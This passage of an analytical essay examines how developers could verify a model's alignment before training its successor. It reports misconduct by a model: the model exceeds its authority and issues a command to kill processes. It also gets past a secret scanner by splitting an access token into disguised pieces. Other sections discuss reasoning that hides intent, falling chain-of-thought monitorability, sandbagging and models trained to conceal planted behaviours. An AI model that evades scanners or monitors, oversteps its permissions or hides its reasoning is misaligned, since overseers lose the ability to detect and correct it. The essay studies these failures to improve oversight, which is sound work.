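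Earlier models had faced the same barrier and given up. Their good behaviour here depended partly on a lack of persistence, so a more capable model could misbehave without having worse aims than its predecessors. This is a serious problem for a rule that verifies generation *n* before allowing generation *n*+1, because a model may pass verification only by giving up too early to misbehave.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the whole token never appeared in what the scanner checked. It told the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner. OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to judge what a whole sequence of actions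 is leading to, since each step may look acceptable by itself.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures. It had also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this one to remember them better. It added a monitor that could follow a whole session and stop it. The company then replayed a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. It judged all the missed actions to be of low severity and restored limited access. When it published its account several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

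That judgement may have understated the severity. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, and the command did no damage only because it timed out.

Tests built from past failures can show whether a developer has fixed them, but the next model may fail in a new way. AISI, which also built its supply-chain test from an earlier incident, calls detecting new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question". Longer tests should help. When OpenAI tested Astra as an always-on agent, it assigned a first task, several related tasks and then a final one, and changed the limits of the agent's authority along the way. The agent exceeded its authority in a moderately serious way in 8.6% of runs with five intermediate tasks and 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI saw no severe violations, but a certifier who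 relied on the shorter test would have underestimated the rate of moderate ones by more than half.

There is therefore a strong case for limited internal use, and the verification rule should treat it as part of gathering the evidence. During this limited use, the model should do ordinary work and have no part in training its successor, so that the developer does not rely on it before verifying it.

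## Evidence from models' reasoning and internal activity

Two models can get the same score on a behavioural test for different reasons. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. As long as the coin stayed there, no one could tell the difference from the agent's score. Similarly, a model may stay within its limits because it respects them or because it suspects it is being tested.

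A certifier therefore needs some evidence beyond behaviour, which can come from the reasoning a model writes as it works or from the activity inside its network. Behavioural testing already relies on the written reasoning. The monitor that graded Astra's replayed tasks read it, and most measures of evaluation awareness use it. If the reasoning becomes less informative, those results become less reliable too.

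### Why developers leave the reasoning alone

A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers of computation, probably around 100 in a frontier model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. When a problem needs more steps than that, the model writes down an intermediate result, reads it back and continues. Developers adopted this written "chain of thought" to make models more capable, but it also produces a record in ordinary language that people and AI monitors can search for plans to cheat.

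A model's chain of thought is useful evidence only if training has not shaped it to look good. If the grader in reinforcement learning can read the chain of thought, it may penalise attempts whose reasoning mentions cheating, and training may then teach the model to cheat without mentioning it. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's conclusion from 2025 research that optimising the reasoning directly may improve performance in the short run, but does not eliminate all misbehaviour and can cause a model to hide its intent.

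OpenAI therefore tries to reward or punish what a model does but not how it reasons. Pachocki explains that training then gives the model no direct incentive to conceal a misaligned aim in its reasoning. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly to protect the reasoning from such training pressure in the long term. The rule must also exclude rewards for expressing good intentions in the reasoning, because a certifier would otherwise be reading text that had been trained to sound aligned.

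Even a developer that always follows the rule gets incomplete evidence. Pachocki acknowledges that a model can act on misaligned tendencies without writing them down if it doesn't need extended reasoning to do so. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several competing laboratories and outside organisations called the method promising but imperfect and possibly fragile. They asked developers to consider how each decision about a model's development would affect its monitorability.

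### Training runs that broke the rule

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had each accidentally broken the rule. OpenAI built a system to detect when graders could see a model's reasoning, ran it over past training, and found that graders could see the reasoning during part of the training of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. After investigating, it concluded that the error was unlikely to have done much damage.

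OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Redwood Research mostly agreed with them in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about the accidental grading. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that did not about as often as two graders that did not see it agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly. OpenAI had also trained models this way on purpose, and all but one of those experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model. The properties OpenAI checked did not change substantially.

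The remaining concern is that a model might have mentioned a misaligned goal only rarely, say in one chain of thought out of a thousand, lost reward for it, and learned to stop. The comparison of graders could not detect an effect that small. Redwood Research put the chance that the training had suppressed mentions of power-seeking or something similarly worrying at perhaps 3%.

A small share of a very large training run can also be a lot of training. In a rough calculation, the reviewer assumed that the run contained ten trillion tokens (the word fragments a model processes), that the error touched 1.5% of it, and that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the scores:

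> 10,000,000,000,000 × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1,500,000,000 tokens.

That may be more training than was used in almost all the published research on how quickly such pressure does damage. OpenAI treats the size of its runs as commercially sensitive, so an outside certifier would need confidential access to check.

Redwood Research thought the affected models' reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging. The accident did more harm to the evidence about the models' goals. A developer that relies on containment can accept that loss, but the verification rule requires checking alignment, for which evidence about goals matters more.

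Anthropic's error was larger. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that graders saw the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that the same fault affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate fault had already exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, concentrated near the end of training. With an earlier model, Opus 4, the company seems not to have clearly decided whether to avoid showing graders the reasoning.

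Redwood Research suggests that inspecting 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have caught the larger fault. A random sample of that size will miss an error present in 8% of examples only about once in 4,000 attempts. It would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller fault. A developer can look for rare faults automatically by changing only the reasoning in a transcript and checking whether the score changes.

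Anthropic relied little on the chain of thought in its risk report, so the error did not undermine its published conclusions much. But the error shows why a certifier should examine the training process as well as the finished model. Redwood Research wrote about Anthropic's mistakes before OpenAI's disclosure, and praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding them.

Correcting the fault may not restore the evidence in the next generation. Developers sometimes train new models on text from older ones, which can pass on a habit of leaving things out. Training that grades only the final output can also change the reasoning. Redwood Research suspects that either could matter more than OpenAI's accident did, so a certifier would want to know which earlier models supplied training data and how their developers had trained them.

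### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that the model was substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessors. The tests follow *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, which proposed three ways to check whether a monitor can learn the truth from what it reads. Researchers can plant a hint and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced the model's answer. They can also set a problem with few possible solutions and ask the monitor which steps the model took, or ask it to predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the model cheated.

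The score combines the share of positive cases that the monitor identifies with the share of negative cases that it correctly clears:

> score = true positive rate × true negative rate.

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest work.

Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Much of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing, and the gap mostly closed when it wrote more. This is somewhat reassuring, because a developer could make a model reason for longer if it accepted the extra computation. But in two of the tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it reasoned for longer. In those tests, the planted information shifted its answers, but its reasoning appeared to justify them on other grounds.

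Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, although OpenAI attributes part of that improvement to flaws in the tests. But monitors that saw both reasoning and actions generally did worse on Astra. The card also reports that Astra can do far more without writing any reasoning. AISI's work suggests that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

The second measure is controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as avoiding a particular word or using only lowercase letters. A model that can do this might also be able to make its reasoning misleading. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra could sometimes escape detection when testers told it to, but Inc. Russia reports that in some OpenAI tests, models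 with more control over their reasoning were no better at escaping detection.

The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study from six months earlier, in March 2026, in which most of the models tested controlled less than 10% of their chains of thought. Reinforcement learning reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten in that study, whereas in Astra controllability rose during reinforcement learning. A certifier who used the March result to predict the readability of the next generation's reasoning would have been badly wrong.

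Pachocki gives three causes for the general decline. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better pretraining has made them much more capable before they write anything. The second and third causes correspond to what OpenAI measured in Astra, while the first is a reason to expect the rule about training to become harder to keep.

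### Whether the new architecture contributed

Shortly before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth" in part of the model. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, explains that information in an ordinary model passes once through each layer before the model writes the next token, while recurrent depth sends it through one block of layers several times. In a 100-layer model that ran a 50-layer block three times, each token would get 200 layers' worth of computation. The design can match an ordinary model with 50% to 90% less computing power, but the extra steps produce no text. Researchers call these unwritten intermediate thoughts "neuralese".

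Greenblatt said that, if the report was true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Pachocki replied that the coverage was confused. He and several colleagues said that OpenAI had limited the technique so that the reasoning stayed legible. He also expected monitoring to get harder for reasons that did not depend on architecture. People on both sides had signed the 2025 position paper (TNW, 2026). Some critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

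OpenAI's system card states that the company is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause the change in controllability. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve what models can do without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. Architecture may therefore have made Astra harder to monitor by helping it reason without writing, even if it did not increase the model's control over what it wrote.

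The critics were therefore right that architecture can matter, but the problem would exist without recurrent depth, as Pachocki said, because the effects of better pretraining and of reinforcement learning would remain. The November study describes its two measures as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

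Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, offer some evidence that developers could reverse the decline. They added a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. Roughly,

> information = uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning − uncertainty after reading it.

Researchers tested the method on three models whose reasoning had been deliberately made less informative. One model's reasoning had been compressed, another's had been trained against a monitor, and the third model had been trained on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three. The method departs from the strict rule against rewarding the reasoning, but it uses no monitor or label for bad thoughts, so it gives the model no direct incentive to sound innocent. However, reasoning can predict an answer perfectly without revealing the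 model's motive for giving it. The method also may not work on a frontier model whose reasoning has become less informative for several reasons at once.

Today, a model's chain of thought is more useful for justifying a delay to the next capability advance than for justifying approval. A clear written plan to sabotage the successor would be strong evidence of misalignment, but the absence of any such sign is weaker evidence of alignment, and weaker for Astra than it was for Sol. OpenAI has said that it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that alignment generalises. A certifier would need that limit set as a number before the next training run.

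### Detectors trained on internal activity

A model's internal activity exists whether or not it writes anything, which makes it the obvious place to look as chains of thought get shorter. At each layer, the activity takes the form of a list of thousands of numbers. In the simplest kind of detector, often called a probe, researchers record those numbers while the model works through examples that they have labelled, for instance as honest or deceptive. They then find the weights that best separate the two groups:

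> score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*.

Here each *a* is one of the activity numbers, each *w* is the weight the detector has learned for it, and *b* is a constant. If the score passes a chosen threshold, the detector raises an alarm. The detector takes little compute to run, and nobody has to understand what the individual numbers represent to use it.

The detector depends on the examples it was built from. If researchers collected the dishonest examples by instructing the model to lie, the detector might detect the instruction rather than the lying. It could then miss a model that deceived people without being instructed to, which is the case a certifier cares about.

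Even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms if deception were rare. If 100 actions in a million were deceptive, a detector that caught 90% of deceptive actions and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Developers could still use the detector to choose transcripts for closer inspection, and a cluster of alarms on one type of task would deserve investigation. But they should not decide whether to go ahead with the next capability advance based on a single alarm.

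Pachocki wants to combine the two approaches by training much larger monitors with direct access to a model's internals. OpenAI's system card lists activation monitoring among the alternatives the company is investigating, so it was not an established replacement for reading Astra's reasoning. Bakker and Anwar found that their training stage also helped probes predict unsafe responses, which suggests that developers may not have to choose between readable reasoning and useful probes.

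It is unclear whether detectors get better or worse as models become more capable. They become more valuable relative to the chain of thought, because more of the reasoning happens outside it. But people have to label the training examples, and they will find it harder to tell which answers are dishonest when they can no longer check the work. Developers can also make a detector unreliable, as they can a chain of thought, by training a model until the detector stops flagging it. This may only teach the model to represent the same intention differently. A certifier should keep at least one detector that the developer has never used in training or to choose between versions of a model.

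### Interpretability research

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal activity represents and how it produces the model's output. Anthropic experimented with several interpretability methods as practical tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to the model's system card.

One of them, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that breaks the activity down into many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it. Attribution graphs trace how features influence one another and the final answer. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activity as input and answer questions about it in ordinary language. The oracle can be wrong, so researchers need to check its answers by other means.

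These methods could help with the dispute over Astra's clean test results. If researchers found features that were active when a model recognised a test, they could suppress those features and repeat the test. If the model then behaved much worse, that would suggest it had behaved well before because it recognised the test. If its behaviour didn't change, that would be some evidence of real alignment, though the researchers might have suppressed the wrong features, or only some of the right ones.

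Interpretability methods can't yet verify a whole model. Pachocki compares interpretability to neuroscience, in which researchers discover small mechanisms but can't fully describe what the system does. If nobody has found a feature for a harmful goal, a certifier still can't conclude that the model lacks that goal. Hubinger's 2023 plan required much more than current methods can provide, since developers would have to pass tests showing that they understood their models well enough to rule out deception.

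Interpretability is currently most useful as evidence for or against a particular explanation of something testers have already seen. Its future value depends on whether its methods keep up with the models. Larger models contain more to explain, and new architectures may require new tools, but capable AI systems could do much of the laborious work of labelling and checking features. If those systems are unverified, people would have to check a good sample of their work.

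### Audits of models with planted flaws

Researchers need models with known flaws to measure how often each of these methods misses a misaligned model. In this kind of alignment audit, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and another group tries to discover what it is.

Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) released 56 such models in *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and does not admit to it when asked directly. The researchers varied both how they planted the behaviours and how they trained the models not to confess. They then built an AI investigator and measured how often it identified the behaviour with different sets of tools.

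Success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the model. Models that had learned their behaviour from artificial documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and more effective training against confessing made auditing harder still. A certifier therefore could not apply a single success rate to a new model. The most effective tools used other AI models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Because these tools work by drawing out behaviour, the benchmark gives little support for replacing behavioural investigation with internal evidence.

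A clean audit is much weaker evidence of alignment for the harder models than for the easier ones. If the chance of misalignment is again 20% beforehand and auditors never raise a false alarm, a clean audit lowers it to about 5% when auditors find 80% of real flaws, but only to about 13% when they find 40%. A developer that measured its auditors on the easier models and applied the result to the harder ones would be far too confident in a clean audit.

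Natural flaws may be even harder to find than planted ones. A planted behaviour is usually simple enough to describe in one sentence, and the investigators know there is something to find. A flaw that develops during months of reinforcement learning might be a loose collection of habits, such as excessive persistence combined with a generous reading of permissions, and might appear only in long tasks. Some natural flaws will be easier to find, because nobody has trained the model to deny them. Success on planted flaws is best treated as a minimum requirement, since it shows only that auditors can find flaws of that sort. If they fail, there is little reason to trust their conclusions about a real model.

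Developers could get a more relevant measurement by testing auditors on past models. They have saved versions of models whose problems were discovered only after testing, such as the long-running model that published its work on GitHub. They could give these versions, along with comparable ones that had caused no trouble, to auditors who didn't know what had gone wrong, and count how often the auditors identified the problem. The sample would be small and would exclude flaws that nobody has noticed, but the flaws it included would have come from ordinary training.

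## How large each capability increment should be

Tests, monitoring and audits all produce evidence about generation *n*, and a certifier has to extrapolate from it to a model that does not exist yet. The limit *Δ* controls how far the certifier has to extrapolate. Setting it requires choosing a unit of capability and then deciding how many units to allow per step. Choosing the unit is harder now than it was in 2023, when developers first wrote such intervals down.

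### The intervals developers wrote down

OpenAI and Anthropic first measured capability increments in effective compute. Anthropic (2023) defined it as roughly the computation it would have taken to train a model without improvements in training techniques. If a new method achieves the same performance with half the computation, a developer that adopts it and uses as much computation as before doubles its effective compute.

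Anthropic's first policy required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also required them every three months, to catch gains from better fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set the interval at a doubling and added tests after any major algorithmic breakthrough. A 64-fold increase would mean six rounds of testing at OpenAI's interval and three at Anthropic's. Anthropic thought more dangerous models might need tests at every doubling too.

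Anthropic combined its fourfold interval with a sixfold safety buffer, so that its warning tests would trigger well before a model became dangerous. Suppose danger begins at 600 units of effective compute and the warning triggers at 100. A model at 99 units passes, and the next test comes at 396 units at the latest. Effective compute can then grow by up to 50% while the evaluators finish testing, and the model will still be below 600 units. The buffer only helps if the developer knows roughly where the danger begins.

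These tests measured what a model could do. Companies did not have to show at either interval that one model was aligned before training the next, so the intervals are a precedent for how to space gates but not for the criteria for passing them.

Both companies later moved away from compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the factor of four but lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six. Anthropic measured improvements in fine-tuning and prompting in months because it had no better metric for them, and it warned that it might replace effective compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July 2026, centres on Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. An unofficial summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives the interval between Risk Reports as three to six months.

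OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer has a compute interval, though its list of changes does not mention the removal. It ties testing to deployment instead, covering every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, any agent that substantially advances the frontier (even if only staff use it), and existing models when the conditions of their use change significantly. OpenAI also tests a model during development if forecasts suggest that it could pose a severe risk before release. METR compared 12 companies' policies and found that nine specified when or how often to evaluate, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment.

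When a release triggers the tests, the size of each step depends on how much the developer has improved its models since the last release. This may be a reasonable way to protect customers, but it doesn't limit how far a certifier has to extrapolate.

### Why compute became a weaker unit

In pretraining, more computation fairly reliably reduces a model's error in predicting text, and Anthropic's first policy used that error to track effective compute. Reinforcement learning weakens this connection because it can make a model much better at mathematics or software without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The gain from each unit of computation also depends heavily on the tasks and graders. OpenAI said in 2025 that it could release better models more often because advances in reasoning produced new capabilities with less training. A limit on pretraining would also not restrain a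 large reinforcement-learning run, such as the one OpenAI began on 28 August 2026.

A trained model can also become more capable without any change in its training compute. It can often do more if it reasons for longer when it works on a task, if several copies check each other's work, or if it has better tools. OpenAI anticipated something similar in one of its 2023 example scenarios, in which staff discover a much more effective prompting technique and therefore raise their forecast of the next model's hacking ability to Critical.

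There is now some evidence that measuring compute misses a lot of progress. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain why Anthropic's models had improved more quickly since October 2025. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on raw compute and still make larger capability advances than before.

Anthropic tried to solve part of this problem in 2024 by defining effective compute in terms of performance on relevant tasks. A model's effective compute had increased fourfold if it improved on the baseline model by as much as four times the training compute would have improved it. But Anthropic planned to track this figure during pretraining and measured later improvements by elapsed time. The definition would amount to a capability index expressed in units of computation if it were applied to finished models.

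A ceiling on raw compute is still useful alongside a better measure of capability, because *Δ* applies to a model that nobody has trained yet. The developer chooses the amount of compute before training begins, whereas performance can't be measured until there is a model to test. Outsiders can also roughly estimate compute from the hardware and electricity involved.

### Calendar time, indexes, task length and named abilities

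Calendar time is the easiest unit to check but the least informative. If the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, six months now bring as much progress as more than 11 months did before. Calendar time is better suited to setting an expiry date for evidence, as SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, argued in its comments on OpenAI's 2023 framework. It said that within a year of a model's release, people will probably have better prompting and fine-tuning methods than any the evaluators tried.

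A capability index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, so it can reflect progress from any source. Its main weakness is that averaging can hide a large gain in one area. If a new model gains 40 points on hacking alone, a simple average of ten benchmarks rises by only four. Developers can also train on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, and once models get nearly everything right, the score stops reflecting further progress. Equal increases in the index can also carry different risks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored two points higher than Claude Sonnet 5 on a public index, but that is little evidence of which would be better at evading a monitor.

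A model might also deliberately do badly on capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging. If OpenAI can't prevent sandbagging, its 2025 framework allows evaluators to use a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored. A certifier measuring *Δ* should do the same, because hidden abilities would make the step look smaller than it is.

METR's time horizon measures capability by the length of task a model can complete. Researchers record how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fit a curve showing how the model's success rate changes with task length. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This measure matters for alignment because an agent that works alone for a week takes many more unreviewed actions than one that works for an hour.

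In 2026, METR's tasks became too easy to measure the best models reliably. In May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. When a model completes nearly every task, its few failures largely determine the estimate, so small changes in the tasks or the method can change the result substantially. A correction METR made to its method in March had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

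If a rule allowed the horizon to double at each step, starting from 16 hours, a model with a 30-hour horizon would be within the limit and one with a 60-hour horizon would be far beyond it, but METR's tasks could not reliably distinguish them. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive because experts may need weeks to complete each one. This problem is especially serious for the plan in which agents trusted with 12-month tasks build a system for 24-month tasks, because twelve months of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times the length at which METR's measurements became unreliable.

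Named abilities are the most directly connected to harm. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level in cybersecurity because the model, given suitable tools and access, could find new vulnerabilities in many kinds of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them with little human guidance. A certifier can learn much more about the danger from that description than from a rise of five index points.

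A scale based on a list of abilities has very few levels. OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium levels in 2025 because they played no part in its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a forum review, defends them as part of a scale from 0 to 4 that helped people compare models. With no level between High and Critical, a model can improve greatly from one to the other before anyone has to act. SaferAI adds that a model just below the threshold on every ability may be more dangerous than one that exceeds a single threshold.

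| Unit | Known before training | Covers reinforcement learning and inference | Registers a jump in one dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | Roughly | Poorly | No |
| Calendar time | Yes | No | No |
| Capability index | Only as a forecast | Yes, if the tests allow enough reasoning | Weakly, because of averaging |
| Task length | Only as a forecast | Yes, up to about 16 hours on METR's tasks | Only if the tasks require that ability |
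| Named abilities | Only as a forecast | Yes | Yes, if the ability is on the list |

A sensible limit would use several of these units together. The developer could forecast how far the index will rise, set a compute ceiling to match, and test the model at intervals during training. The run would stop as soon as the model reached the limit on the index or crossed a named threshold. Mid-run tests need a margin for error because, as Anthropic noted in 2023, an unfinished model may lack abilities that later fine-tuning will bring out. The developer should also commit to the units in writing before the run, so that it can't later choose whichever measure makes the new model look closest to the old one.

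### A simple model of step size

Suppose a developer wants to raise capability by 30 points on an index, and verification takes four weeks at each gate. That is close to Anthropic's 2024 target, which was to finish its full capability assessment and reach a decision within about a month. Suppose also that the risk of a serious alignment failure at each step is

> risk per step = 0.0001 × (step size)².

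Suppose, for illustration, that a 10-point step has a 1% risk, a five-point step has a 0.25% risk, and each step takes four weeks to check. Advancing 30 points in three steps would then have a total risk of about 3% and need 12 weeks of checking, while doing it in six steps would reduce the risk to about 1.5% but need 24 weeks.

In the table's proportional-risk column, each point gained instead carries an assumed 0.1% risk, no matter how the developer divides the points into steps.

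| Step size | Gates | Total risk if it grows with the square | Total risk if it is proportional | Weeks of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 9% | 3% | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 3% | 3% | 12 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.5% | 3% | 24 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.6% | 3% | 60 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.3% | 3% | 120 |

If the risk of each step grows with the square of its size, halving the step size halves the total risk but doubles the number of checks. If risk is proportional to step size, smaller steps take more time without reducing the total risk. They could even increase it if every check carried the same chance of a serious mistake regardless of step size. At 1% per check, six checks would be about twice as risky as three, because errors compound across generations.

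The case for small steps therefore depends on risk growing faster than the size of the step. This seems likely, because a larger jump takes the new model further from the situations in which researchers tested the old one and leaves the old model less able to supervise the new one. These effects could multiply, in which case risk would grow roughly with the square of the step size.

The argument for proportional risk is that some dangers depend on how capable a model is, not on how it got there. If models become able to hide their intentions at a particular level of capability, a developer has to pass that level once, whatever the size of its steps. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection about the first system capable of taking over is an argument of this kind. Small steps would at least make that system more similar to models researchers had already studied.

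Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth, but developers could begin to, because they have saved versions of models from many stages of training. Researchers could use each version to predict how often later ones would misbehave, then see how the prediction errors grow with the difference in capability. If doubling the difference much more than doubled the errors, that would support small steps. The result would cover only failures that tests can detect, but it would be better than choosing *Δ* by intuition.

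The model also gives a best step size if we put a price on delay. Carlsmith's test for further delay supplies one: the background risk that people face during each year of waiting. Let *h* be that risk, *c* the length of verification in years and *k* the constant in the risk formula, here 0.0001. Assuming that verification delays the whole sequence, the sum of misalignment risk and the cost of delay is smallest when

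> step size = √(*h* × *c* / *k*).

With *h* at 0.75%, the higher of Carlsmith's two figures, the best step is about 2.4 points, and the 30-point rise takes 12 or 13 gates and about 50 weeks of checking. With *h* at 0.1%, his lower figure, the best step is about 0.9 points and the checking takes more than two and a half years. These results rest on invented starting numbers. But whatever the starting numbers, the best step halves if the risk constant *k* quadruples, so steps should therefore shrink as models approach dangerous abilities. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed the company to limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase if a model was only just below a capability threshold.

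### Abilities that appear suddenly

In the model, each point of capability is about as risky as any other, which would not hold if a new ability appeared suddenly. SaferAI gives the example of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its instructions, which went from emerging to fully developed over a fivefold increase in compute. A developer that tested at every fourfold increase might find almost no sign of such an ability at one test and a nearly complete version at the next. Testing at every doubling would usually allow two tests while the ability was developing. SaferAI thinks another important ability could emerge over a threefold increase or less, in which case even testing at every doubling might be too infrequent.

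OpenAI's approach in 2023 was to learn from each deployment before attempting the next. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi wrote that the biggest danger of this approach was that a developer would fail to anticipate what comes next just when something discontinuous happens. Good results from many small steps would then make the developer more confident just before that confidence became unjustified.

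One reply is that abilities often look more sudden than they are. Suppose a cyberattack has ten stages and fails if any stage fails. A model that succeeds at each stage 80% of the time completes the attack about 11% of the time, and raising its success rate at each stage to 95% raises that figure to about 60%. Evaluators who tested only the complete attack would see a sudden jump, while those who tested each stage would see steady improvement and have some warning. But steady improvement at each stage doesn't make the jump harmless, because a real attacker also needs all ten stages to work.

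Small steps also limit how far a developer can go past a sudden change before anyone examines it. Suppose the new ability appears 12 points into the 30-point rise. With ten-point steps, the next gate comes eight points later, at 20; with five-point steps, it comes three points later, at 15. The difference matters most if the ability helps a model deceive its evaluators, since a model that has barely acquired it will probably make more mistakes.

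No step size can guarantee that the first model with a dangerous ability is safe to train, because tests can only find an ability that already exists. The developer therefore needs to contain the model during training as well as verify its alignment before the next advance. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a model overshot the next safety level, the company would immediately lock down access to it and decide whether to delete it.

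### Drift that no single comparison reveals

Small steps make a gradual decline in alignment harder to detect. If the rate of misbehaviour rises by one percentage point per generation, from 2% to 3% to 4%, each rise can look like random variation while the total becomes large.

Dividing the same decline into smaller steps makes it harder to detect. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many test tasks. Halving the step also doubles the number of gates, so a developer that wanted the same chance of noticing the decline at each gate would need about eight times as many tasks in total. The simple model leaves out this increase because verification in it takes four weeks whatever the size of the step.

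The best reply is to compare each candidate with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor. In the example, the baseline misbehaves in 2% of tasks and the model three steps later in 5%. If each model is tested on 1,000 tasks, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times. Anthropic used a similar method for capability in 2024. It compared each new model with the last one that had undergone a full assessment, so that a series of small improvements would eventually trigger another full assessment.

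For alignment, the baseline should stay the same for several generations, and the certifier should keep it running so that it can run new tests on both the baseline and newer models. This would also reveal drift in the tests themselves, such as a benchmark whose tasks have become too easy to recognise. An absolute limit on the chance of misalignment is still necessary, because the baseline may itself have serious flaws.

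### The fixed cost of each gate

A developer that has to stop for four weeks at every gate has a reason to want fewer gates. It may skip one, argue that the latest training run was too minor to count, or treat the whole procedure as a formality. Zvi warned in 2023 that developers could nullify a safety framework's value by optimising for ticking its boxes. The history of written intervals somewhat supports this worry, since Anthropic doubled its calendar interval within about a year and OpenAI's compute interval disappeared. Both companies had other reasons to change their methods, so this doesn't prove that they found frequent testing too burdensome.

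Some checking costs do not depend on the number of gates. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. A developer pays for this kind of monitoring for as long as its models run, so dividing the same work into more steps would not increase the cost.

Developers can reduce the rest of the burden by making most gates quick and only some thorough. Anthropic's 2024 policy began with a preliminary assessment and required a full one only after a large enough change. OpenAI's 2025 framework combines automated "scalable evaluations" with occasional "deep dives", which can include expert attacks and outside testing. OpenAI also expects most deployments to reuse existing safeguards with little new testing. Under the verification rule, developers could similarly carry the safety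 case forward while reviewers concentrate on what has changed.

The formula for the best step size suggests that if verification took one week instead of four and was equally reliable, the best step would be half as long. The total risk and the total time spent on checking would also halve. With *h* at 0.75%, the developer would pass through 25 gates in 25 weeks.

Automated tests take little work to run partly because they repeat familiar scenarios, which are the easiest for a model to recognise. A gate that consisted only of such tests might miss most misaligned models, and a developer could pass many such gates with little evidence of alignment. Full reviews therefore have to follow a schedule that the developer can't postpone. Passing a quick gate should not move the baseline from which the certifier measures how far capability may advance before the next full review. A developer that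 skipped a quick gate would then lose an early warning without gaining any extra room to advance.

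## How long verification takes compared with training

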